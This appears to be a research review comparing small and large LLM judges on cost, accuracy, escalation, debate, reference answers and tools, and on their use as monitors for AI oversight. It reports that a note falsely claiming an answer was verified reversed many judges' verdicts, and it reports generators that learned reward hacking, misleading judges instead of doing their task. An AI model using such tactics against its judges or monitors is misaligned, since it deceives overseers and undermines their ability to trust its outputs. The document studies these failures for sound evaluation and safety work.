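Jev costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, 0.36% of GPT-6 Astra's fee, and its median delay is 0.15 seconds. It keeps up with Astra when the evidence is visible in the text but falls behind when the judge has to work something out. Both score at least 99% on pairs of programs in which the bug is easy to see. Jev is 21 points behind on programming problems that require tracing what the code does and 28 points behind on logic puzzles.

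Wrong labels partly explain the tie on RewardBench. When a member of the team checked the disputed items in a sample of 400 without seeing the labels, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 points higher than Jev. The gap on JudgeBench remained after the same check. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of the 69 items where the two judges disagreed, and with Jev on one.

Subramanian tested whether such gaps come from small size or from the lack of reasoning by comparing Kev-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, which comes from the same base model. Kev-4B, which judged without reasoning and had a checklist but no reference answer, scored 68.3% on JudgeBench. Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% by reasoning first, so most of Kev-4B's deficit comes from not reasoning. However, Kev-4B takes 0.7 seconds per request on a laptop, compared with about two minutes with reasoning.

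Some of these judges are also easy to fool. Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer in each pair, saying the answer had been checked and was correct. The note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts, 32% of Kev-4B's, and 77% of Qwen3.5-4B's when it ran without reasoning. It reversed only 2% of GPT-5.6's and none of DReX-Max's. DReX-Max is a 27-billion-parameter model that also writes nothing. The weakness depends on the model, so a developer has to test for it before using a cheap judge on text from a generator that might try to influence the judge.

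### Passing doubtful cases to a larger judge

Because Jev returns probabilities, a system can use Jev's high-confidence judgments and send only the remaining cases to a larger judge. Li and colleagues' rule for pairs of answers has four steps.

1. Jev judges the pair twice, with the answers in both orders.
2. The system averages the two probabilities that answer A is better.
3. If the average for either answer is at least 90%, the system accepts that answer.
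4. Otherwise it sends the pair to GPT-6 Astra, which judges it without seeing Jev's verdict. GPT-6 Astra's verdict is final.

Suppose Jev gives A 96% when A comes first and 90% when A comes second. The average is 93%, so the system accepts A. If the figures are 80% and 70%, the average is 75%, so GPT-6 Astra decides. Jev's two calls cost almost nothing by comparison, so the total cost depends almost entirely on how many pairs the system sends to GPT-6 Astra.

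| Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Jev alone | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Two new sets, tested live (570) | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

Escalation can beat the larger judge, as it did on RewardBench, because Jev is sometimes confidently right where GPT-6 Astra is wrong. In an earlier version of the study, where just over half of the pairs came from JudgeBench, escalation kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its fee. In the enlarged set, where 83% of the pairs come from RewardBench, the same rule is 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra at 41% of its fee. A single savings figure therefore means little without knowing how many hard cases the set contains.

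The threshold needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. For each possible threshold, the developer checks how much accuracy the system would lose compared with the larger judge, then picks the cheapest threshold that loses at most two points. With few examples, the measured loss is unreliable, so Li and colleagues recommend using a pessimistic estimate:

d − 1.645 × s / √n

Here d is the average difference in accuracy between the system and the larger judge, s is its standard deviation across examples, and n is the number of examples. Suppose the system gets 2 of 100 examples wrong that the larger judge gets right, and the reverse never happens. The measured loss is 2 points, which seems acceptable, but s is 0.14, so the pessimistic estimate is a loss of 4.3 points. This happened on one of the new sets, and the rule raised the threshold from 90% to 95%. In simulations with about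 100 examples, choosing the threshold by the measured loss led to a real loss of more than two points nearly half the time. With the pessimistic rule, this happened about 5% of the time.

Escalation works only if the cheap judge has low confidence when it is wrong. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash cost little, but they were too confident in their mistakes on JudgeBench, and systems that used them as the first judge scored 7.4 and 4.4 points below GPT-6 Astra there. GPT-4.1 mini, by contrast, was confident in so few of its JudgeBench verdicts that the system escalated 92% of the pairs and saved almost nothing.

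Subramanian found the same contrast with Claude Opus 5.5 as the larger judge. On LLMBar, a 27-billion-parameter quick-verdict model matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy while sending only 17% of the pairs to Opus. With Kev-4B as the first judge, the system had to send 80% of the pairs to Opus to come within a point of Opus's accuracy.

The savings from escalation also look smaller when the comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-6 Astra. On Li and colleagues' public benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 91.1% at half the fee of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 90.0%. Escalating to GPT-6 Astra scored 90.2% for a third of GPT-6 Astra's fee, so GPT-5.6 Sol alone was more accurate and cost somewhat more. Escalating from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.2% for 17% of GPT-6 Astra's fee, although this escalation threshold had not been fixed in advance.

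### Mistakes that a larger judge repeats

Escalation can't correct an error that both judges make. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how common such errors are when judges check outputs against written criteria. They compared Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open model of the same kind, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments of outputs that included chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and dialogues.

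The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two quick-verdict models, but each quick-verdict model did significantly worse in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Escalating to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Replacing the three language models with larger ones from the same companies didn't help, because the larger models repeated the same errors.

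On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong. Those questions have definite answers, which a judge can find by reasoning. Many of the criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's study ask for a rating on a scale, and on most of these sets the judges tended to give lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria don't mention. If so, some of the shared errors are disagreements about how to use the scale, and a larger model can't infer the convention from the criteria.

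### Newer models and falling prices

Newer models have overtaken all of Soumik's judges, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026. The closest substitute is Li and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, successors to two of those judges. With identical instructions and one call each, Flash scored 92.1% on RewardBench, which tests preferences, and Pro scored 94.3%, a gap as small as that between many older models. Flash was 11 points behind on JudgeBench, which tests hard questions with definite answers. Nobody has tested whether Soumik's combined strategy would close the JudgeBench gap.

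The price of a given level of accuracy has fallen quickly. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scores 71.7% on JudgeBench and costs $1.95 per 1,000 judgments. Gemini 3 Flash scores 4 points higher at about a quarter of that price, and Jev scores 7 points higher than GPT-4.1 at about 1/44 of GPT-4.1's price.

Cheaper calls make elaborate procedures more affordable for small and large judges alike. At a fixed budget, the result depends on the ratio between the two judges' prices, which can move either way. Falling prices also shrink the savings from escalation. In the live test, escalation cut the fee from $16.60 to $12.50 per 1,000 pairs. That saves $4,100 on a million pairs but only 41 cents on a hundred, which would hardly justify the work of labelling examples to set the threshold.

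## How much does a small judge gain from a critic, a reference answer or a tool?

Specialised prompts, finer scores and repeated calls can only help a judge use the abilities it already has. A developer can also give the judge something it lacks. A reference answer supplies knowledge, and a tool such as a code interpreter supplies reliable calculation. A critic is a separate model that argues for or against the generator's answer before the judge decides. It is harder to classify, because it may point to a step the judge could have checked itself, or it may be a better judge whose opinion the original judge copies.

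### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on problems with checkable answers. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether the solution is correct and argues for that conclusion. A weaker model then gives the verdict. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend a position it has judged wrong. In the baseline, called consultancy, only the proposer argues.

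The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, which come with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and then produce one more grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues measure the judge by macro-F1, as ProfBench does. Here macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "wrong". The strongest coding proposer solved 74% of its problems. A judge that accepted all its solutions would score 85 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", for a macro-F1 of about 42 out of 100.

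The table shows how many points of macro-F1 debate gained over consultancy. The critic's lead, calculated from the paper's error rates, is the macro-F1 of the critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the solution.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Critic's lead | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 19 | 14.0 |
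| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1 | −0.2 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | −6 | 1.4 |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. The gains on puzzles are imprecise, with 95% intervals running from about 6 to about 25 points. A simpler judge prompt cut the first gain from 14 points to 7. The proposer solves more problems than the judge in every pairing, but the weaker model isn't always small, since Claude Opus 4.5 was a frontier model a few months before its successor.

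Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong programs. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of them with consultancy and about 33% with debate. It rejected about 5% of the correct programs either way.

On the puzzles, hearing the proposer's defence without a critic's reply made the judge more likely to accept a solution, whether it was right or wrong. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the solution, it wrongly accepted 13% of all solutions and wrongly rejected 11%. Adding the proposer's defence nearly eliminated the false rejections but raised false acceptances to 18%. When a critic joined the discussion too, false acceptances fell to 8% and false rejections stayed near zero.

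### What the judge does with the criticism

One programming task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the top node's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program without a critic, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. It rejected the program because the resulting tree would have a total of 5 instead of 3.

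The judge could easily follow this argument once another model had raised it. A similar hint might have been enough for it to see the flaw in the proof about polygons.

GPT-OSS-20B handled a similar objection badly. The proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct output is 1, and the critic named that input as a failure. The judge then wrote a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0, though it has no such rule, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

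To find out how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. With a critic present, judges in the three successful pairings had done so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B checked in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges apparently often relied on summarising what the critic said. No person verified the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drops are large.

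Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. It isn't enough that models are better at checking than at solving, because that was true of the proposer's model in all five pairings.

Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the experiment can't show whether each one matters separately. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the difference just as well. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a less technical account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, recommends testing both conditions on a small labelled sample before relying on a critic for a new kind of task.

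### One critique, and who writes it

A single critique gave judges nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening argument gave the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. With the two Qwen models, judging a solution cost about 1.6 cents alone, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate. When a second proposer wrote and defended its own solution, the two Qwen judges' scores either didn't change measurably or got worse.

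Elasky and colleagues also replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model and tried both with a simpler prompt. The table gives macro-F1 on the same programming problems. All the critiques come from the 122B model.

| What the judge sees | 35B, original prompt | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B, original prompt | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
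| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

With one critique, the small judge beats the larger judge without it by 4 to 6 points. When both get the critique, they tie. This is one of the few experiments in which a small judge matches a larger one given the same help.

The larger model still takes part in every verdict, though, because it writes the critique. Its own agree-or-disagree verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 86, slightly above any judge in the table. In the three successful pairings, the judges that read one critique were wrong on 11%, 9% and 20% of solutions, and the critics were wrong on 11%, 9% and 22%. A developer who trusted the critic could skip the judge and lose almost no accuracy. The judge is useful only if the critic might be careless or dishonest, and nobody instructed these critics to mislead.

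The 122B columns help separate the benefit of new information from the benefit of a second look, because the critic and the judge there are the same model. The critic has no knowledge that the judge lacks, but its critique still added about 5 points. Part of that gain probably comes from asking the same model in a different way, since the critic's prompt differs from the judge's. The 35B judge gained 10 to 18 points from the same critiques, and the gain beyond 5 points is a rough estimate of the benefit from the critic's greater ability.

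Critics also invent errors. On code, they objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases, usually because they traced it wrongly. In one case, the critic skipped a line that reduces a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the missing line. On the puzzles, critics invented errors in less than 2% of cases, perhaps because a claim about a coloured grid is easy to check against the examples.

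### Why earlier debates helped less

Debate began as a proposal for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and the first experiments with language models gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported clear gains from debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, so the debate gave the judge evidence from it. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

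In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The gains from debate over consultancy were smaller, and they were weak or absent in the settings closest to those of Elasky and colleagues, where the judge sees everything. The two studies used different rules as well as different models. Even in Kenton and colleagues' freest form of debate, the second debater had to oppose the first, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree. Judges from 2024 may also have summarised arguments without checking them, as GPT-OSS-20B did, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test this. The form of debate tested in *SLMJury* lowered accuracy.

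Bad answer keys can make debate look worse than it is, because a debater can truthfully defend a sensible program that a broken test rejects. In earlier experiments by Elasky's group on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the answers that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The group traced this to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests, and an automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

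Giving the judge a limited ability to check facts can also backfire. In a small test with Llama models, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model debated 106 questions about fictional countries, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Only the debaters had a description of the countries, but the judge could ask another model whether the description supported a given statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

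| Judge | No questions | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Sometimes the judge asked about an honest statement and got a "no" because of a detail the description left out. Other times it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took this as support for the whole argument. The second mistake accounted for about 80% of the small judge's new errors. The 70B judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, though in only 39 debates. The small judge's increase is less certain than the large one's, since there were only three debates per question. The small judge's error rate without any questions, about ten times the larger judge's on the same debates, is more informative.

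### A good reference or a better judge?

A judge with a reference answer doesn't need a critic if it can tell whether the answer it is judging matches the reference. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with and without a reference answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, each taking about an hour to prepare. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Before adding them, they found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for these questions were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and people marked each answer as right or wrong.

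The study measures agreement between judge and experts by Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge agrees with the experts on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by luck, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A kappa of 0 means the judge agrees with the experts no more often than it would by luck.

Every judge did better with an expert's reference, and Qwen2.5-7B with a reference could beat GPT-4o without one. The judge's own solution is not an adequate substitute. When GPT-4o used its own solution as the reference to pick the correct answer from a pair, kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't, so it failed on the questions where a developer most needs a judge. Zhou and colleagues saw the same weakness in verifiers that solve the problem first.

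Krumdick and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference, on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference given to the judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Altered so that it is wrong | 0.21 |

A model's reference answer, if confirmed correct, is nearly as useful to a judge as an expert's, and the difference could be due to chance. A wrong reference is far worse than none, and references may be wrong whenever a large model writes them, as GPT-5.6 did for JudgeBench.

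### Comparing final answers

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured the effect of a reference answer across a wider range of model sizes. Their benchmark has 2,000 human-labelled answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Exactly half are correct, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5% | 44.2% |
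| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% |

Qwen3-4B with a reference answer beats Qwen3-235B without one by 12 points. When both have the reference, the larger model leads by 2 points, compared with 6 when neither has it. So the reference helps the smaller judge more, but only if that judge is good enough to use it. Llama-3.2-1B gained nothing. It scored below 50% with or without the reference, probably because many of its replies contained no usable verdict.

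Comparing an answer with a reference can still be hard, because a judge may have to recognize that an unsimplified formula equals the reference or that two lists give the same solutions in a different order. Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 cases on which five good judges had split three to two. Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% on these cases and GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.9%. Since 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%, so Qwen3-4B may have little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in these cases. CompassVerifier-3B, a model of similar size trained specifically to compare answers, scored 84.6%, so training closed most of the gap with the larger model.

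Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for science questions using a different benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*. They collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model answered them in about 4,500 tokens on average, and experts marked each response against a reference answer. Every judge saw the reference answer and the full response. When judges could write only a few tokens, xVerify-0.5B, a specialist model with half a billion parameters, judged 88.8% of responses correctly, compared with 85.3% for the general model Qwen2.5-32B.

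The specialist lost its lead once the judges could reason at length. Qwen3-14B reached 91.1%, against 88.6% for xVerify-0.5B and 90.9% for the best specialist, which has 9 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B scored only 84.7%, so size alone was again a poor predictor. Which type of judge did better also depended on the subject. With short outputs, the specialists accepted 54% to 65% of the correct mathematics answers, while the general models accepted 76% to 92%. In chemistry, where the same substance may appear as "NaCl" or "sodium chloride", the specialists accepted about 95% of the correct answers and the general models 62% to 83%.

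These results apply to questions with a short final answer. A reference helps less with proofs, because two correct proofs may take different routes.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

For some checks, an ordinary program can do the part a small judge is bad at, without a known answer or a stronger model. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) starts with a simple test in which a Llama model with 1 billion parameters checks sums of three-digit numbers. The model's accuracy falls steadily as the sums get longer, but most of the drop disappears when it writes a line of code for a computer to run.

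Their method uses this to choose among many solutions to a problem.

1. A small model writes up to 64 solutions.
2. For each one, the same model writes code that repeats the calculations, and an interpreter runs it.
3. The model compares the output with the solution and discards the solution if they disagree.
4. A version of the model trained to score solutions rates those that remain.
5. The system adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

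For factual questions, the model uses a search tool instead of the interpreter and compares the solution with the documents it finds.

Kang and colleagues argue that tools help small models because these models can't memorise much. A judge that has to decide whether a + b = c, where a and b can each take M values, faces about 2M³ possible equations, or 2 billion for numbers below 1,000. They prove that a model trained on such examples must store an amount of information that grows with M³ to be nearly always right. If a tool does the addition, the model doesn't need to store any of this information.

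The theorem overstates how much a model must memorise, since a model can learn the procedure for addition without memorising every sum. It also assumes that the model always gives the tool the right calculation. Even so, the tool should help small judges more than large ones, because small models make more mistakes in long calculations and the interpreter makes none.

Catching more wrong solutions also improves selection, as a case with two attempts shows. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. The judge recognises a correct attempt with probability q and a wrong one with probability p, and the system tosses a coin if the judge rates both the same. The chance of ending up with a correct attempt is

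(1 + p + q) / 4

With q at 90%, raising p from 60% to 90% lifts this from 62.5% to 70%. The gain is modest because the judge can't help when both attempts are wrong.

With this method, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 outperformed Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. This result compares how well the models solved problems, and the small model's repeated attempts contributed to its success along with the better checking. Kang and colleagues had also trained the small model to imitate a larger model's checks, both in writing the code and in scoring solutions. Even after that training, it struggled to check calculations without the tool, which suggests that the tool added something the small model couldn't learn from the larger one.

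A tool runs only the checks the judge chooses. In the polygon proof, a few lines of code could have disproved the claimed one-to-one match by counting the smallest case. A very small judge could run that code, but it would first have to identify the step as doubtful. If every calculation in a solution is right but the method is wrong, code that only repeats the calculations will not detect the error.

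## Does AI oversight need bigger judges?

A judge that picks the best of several attempts is useful as long as it beats a random pick. Oversight requires more, because its purpose is to notice when an AI system makes a serious mistake or exceeds its instructions, ideally before anyone is harmed. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. The monitor reviews the other agent's actions and the text in which that agent plans them. The monitor is also a judge, but it decides whether behaviour is acceptable rather than whether an answer is correct.

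### The case for each

Small judges are cheap enough to check every output. At the prices that Li, Miao and colleagues measured in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs $1,218 to judge 100,000 short outputs. If a system produces a million outputs a day and the daily budget is $1,218, Astra could check only 10% of them, so even with perfect judgment it would catch only about a tenth of the bad ones. Jev, the cheapest of the quick-verdict judges they tested, could check all million for $44.

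Checking every output matters for stopping individual bad ones, but much less for estimating how common they are. If 1% of outputs are bad, checking a random sample of 10,000 with an error-free judge is enough to place the rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%, however many outputs there are. A developer who only wants that estimate can pay to run the best available judge on the sample.

Small judges also often have open weights, so a developer or regulator can run them on its own machines, read their probabilities and activations, and be sure that the provider hasn't changed them. Larger models such as GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B have open weights too, so this is more an argument for open weights than for small size.

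A small judge may also seem more independent of the frontier model it checks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing a reference answer. The researchers also asked the same questions as multiple choice to measure each model's actual accuracy and how closely its mistakes matched each judge's.

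All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The smaller judges were less impartial. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the larger ones. However, Goel and colleagues confirmed Kim and colleagues' finding that more capable models share more of their mistakes, so a frontier judge may be more likely to make the same mistakes as a frontier generator.

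One argument for larger judges is that judges catch a smaller share of a generator's errors when the generator is stronger, as Zhou and colleagues found. If generators keep improving and the judge doesn't, it will accept more of their errors as correct.

Large judges also have an advantage where nobody has labels, because a large judge with one plain prompt needs no tuning. Most of the procedures that brought a small judge close to a larger one used answers already marked right or wrong to search for prompts, set thresholds or decide when a critic helps. Nobody has such labels for flawed research plans written by future models. Elasky and colleagues call it an open hypothesis that critics would help where no program can mark the answers, as in creative writing or the design of experiments. Without labels, though, nobody knows how accurate the large judge is either.

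### Ten thousand outputs, one hundred of them bad

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are bad. Judge A correctly classifies 85% of both the bad outputs and the harmless ones, and judge B correctly classifies 88% of each. This 3-point difference is slightly larger than the gap that remained on competition proofs between Naik and colleagues' small-model ensemble and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

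| Who checks | Bad outputs caught | Bad outputs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 85 | 15 | 1,485 | 5% |
| B alone | 88 | 12 | 1,188 | 7% |
| A, then B on what A flags | 75 | 25 | 178 | 30% |
| A set to flag more, then B | 84 | 16 | 396 | 17% |

Neither judge is adequate alone. More than nine in ten of the outputs that each judge flags are harmless, and a person would need 131 hours to review A's flagged outputs and 106 hours to review B's, at five minutes each. For half of B's flagged outputs to be harmful, B would have to clear 99.1% of the harmless outputs instead of 88%.

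How flagged cases are handled therefore matters more than a few points of accuracy. Having B recheck the outputs that A flags cuts false alarms by 88%, while replacing A with B cuts them by only 20%. Rechecking also lets ten more bad outputs through, because both judges must now flag an output. Setting A to flag more readily catches most of these. If A's scores for bad and harmless outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, A can catch 95% of the bad outputs by flagging about a third of the harmless ones. B then reads about a third of all outputs. Together they catch 84 bad outputs, almost as many as B alone, with a third of the false alarms.

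The figures in both two-stage rows hold only if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so B would confirm more of A's false alarms than the table shows.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Elasky and colleagues point out that, in training, accepting a bad output reinforces flawed reasoning in the generator, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. A judge with A's error rates might be acceptable there. But if a monitor wrongly halted a working agent 1,485 times, users would probably switch the monitor off.

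### When the generator trains against the judge

Benchmarks measure a judge on outputs that nobody optimised to score well with it. Training rewards the generator for whatever the judge scores highly, so the generator can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a judge gives top marks to one bad output in 1,000. A benchmark with a few hundred items will probably miss the flaw. A generator that tries 1,000 random bad outputs has a 63% chance of getting top marks for at least one, and training then makes similar outputs more common.

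In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's accuracy on fixed answers predicts how training with that judge turns out. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct and used them to train small Qwen3 judges. They then trained three generators, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to earn high scores from the small judges, and used GPT-OSS-120B to score the results. The agreement column below shows how closely each small judge matched GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

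| Small judge | Agreement on fixed answers | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | Rise to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | Rise to a high level |

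The 4B judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet generators trained with it earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, while those trained with the 14B judges did not. A benchmark would have ranked these judges in the wrong order. Among the judges that don't reason, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, size helped only a little. With larger judges, the generators' scores peaked higher and fell later, but every generator was hacking its judge by the end.

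The 4B judge's success was also partly only apparent. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of its generators, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that the outputs consistently misled the judge instead of doing the task. The generator had learned to exploit a weakness that the small judge shared with GPT-OSS-120B. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. It preferred this generator's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times didn't fix the problem. Both of these larger judges date from 2025, and a newer one might not be misled, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large judge will catch whatever fools a small one.

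Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute to use in training, because they must read every output the generator produces. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs for the judge as for the training itself. Training was roughly six times slower when the judge compared pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one separately.

### Turning the pressure up and down

A toy experiment from 2026 shows the effect of pressure more clearly, because the experimenters could control its strength. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. An agent sees the whole image, names the object in it, and chooses which cells to reveal. The agent tries only to convince the judge, so it will name the wrong object if it can find four cells that support that answer better than any four support the right one.

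The experimenters set the pressure with a method called quantilization. The agent ranks all 58,905 possible sets of four cells by how well they convince the judge, then picks one at random from the top k. It therefore always shows the most convincing set when k = 1 and a completely random set when k = 58,905. In a second version, modelled on debate, an opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the agent's answer.

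At first the judge was frozen after learning from random cells. As the agent working alone became more selective, its answers became less accurate on all six sets of images, by between 3.1 and 22.8 points. With an opponent, accuracy at full pressure stayed between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the level for random cells. The opponent prevented most of the damage, but even at the best level of pressure, debate beat random cells by at most 2.9 points.

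The experimenters then let the judge keep learning from the cells that the agent actually chose, and showed it the agent's answer. On handwritten digits, the agent working alone was right 94.4% of the time, and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. On an altered set of clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. Once the judge had learned what to expect, the opponent made almost no difference. (The agent also searched only 1,296 sets of cells in this part, so the pressure was not quite the same.)

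Retraining protected this judge without making it larger, but the retraining used the true label of every image, and overseers often have no such labels. Large language models are also far more complicated than these classifiers, and a judge that can follow arguments might gain more from debate.

### Judges and newer generators

A judge can go out of date as generators improve, even if no generator trains against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on four weak generators' answers to Olympiad-style mathematics problems, of which the generators solved 17% to 26%. They then tested the judges on answers from five stronger generators, which solved 42% to 50%. Each judge chose between a correct and a wrong answer from the same generator, and got credit only if it picked the correct one in both orders of presentation.

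The table shows changes in accuracy, in points. Each range covers three ways of training the judge.

| Judge | Moving to stronger generators | Gain from retraining on them | Moving to new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 to −3.2 | 0.3 to 7.0 | −5.9 to −2.1 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.0 to −1.6 | 2.0 to 7.6 | −6.4 to +0.6 |
| Mistral-24B | −6.2 to −0.9 | 1.1 to 5.9 | −10.2 to −2.4 |

Every judge was less accurate on answers from stronger generators, and the 24-billion-parameter judge did not consistently lose less accuracy than the two smaller ones. It also lost the most accuracy of the three on questions not in its training data.

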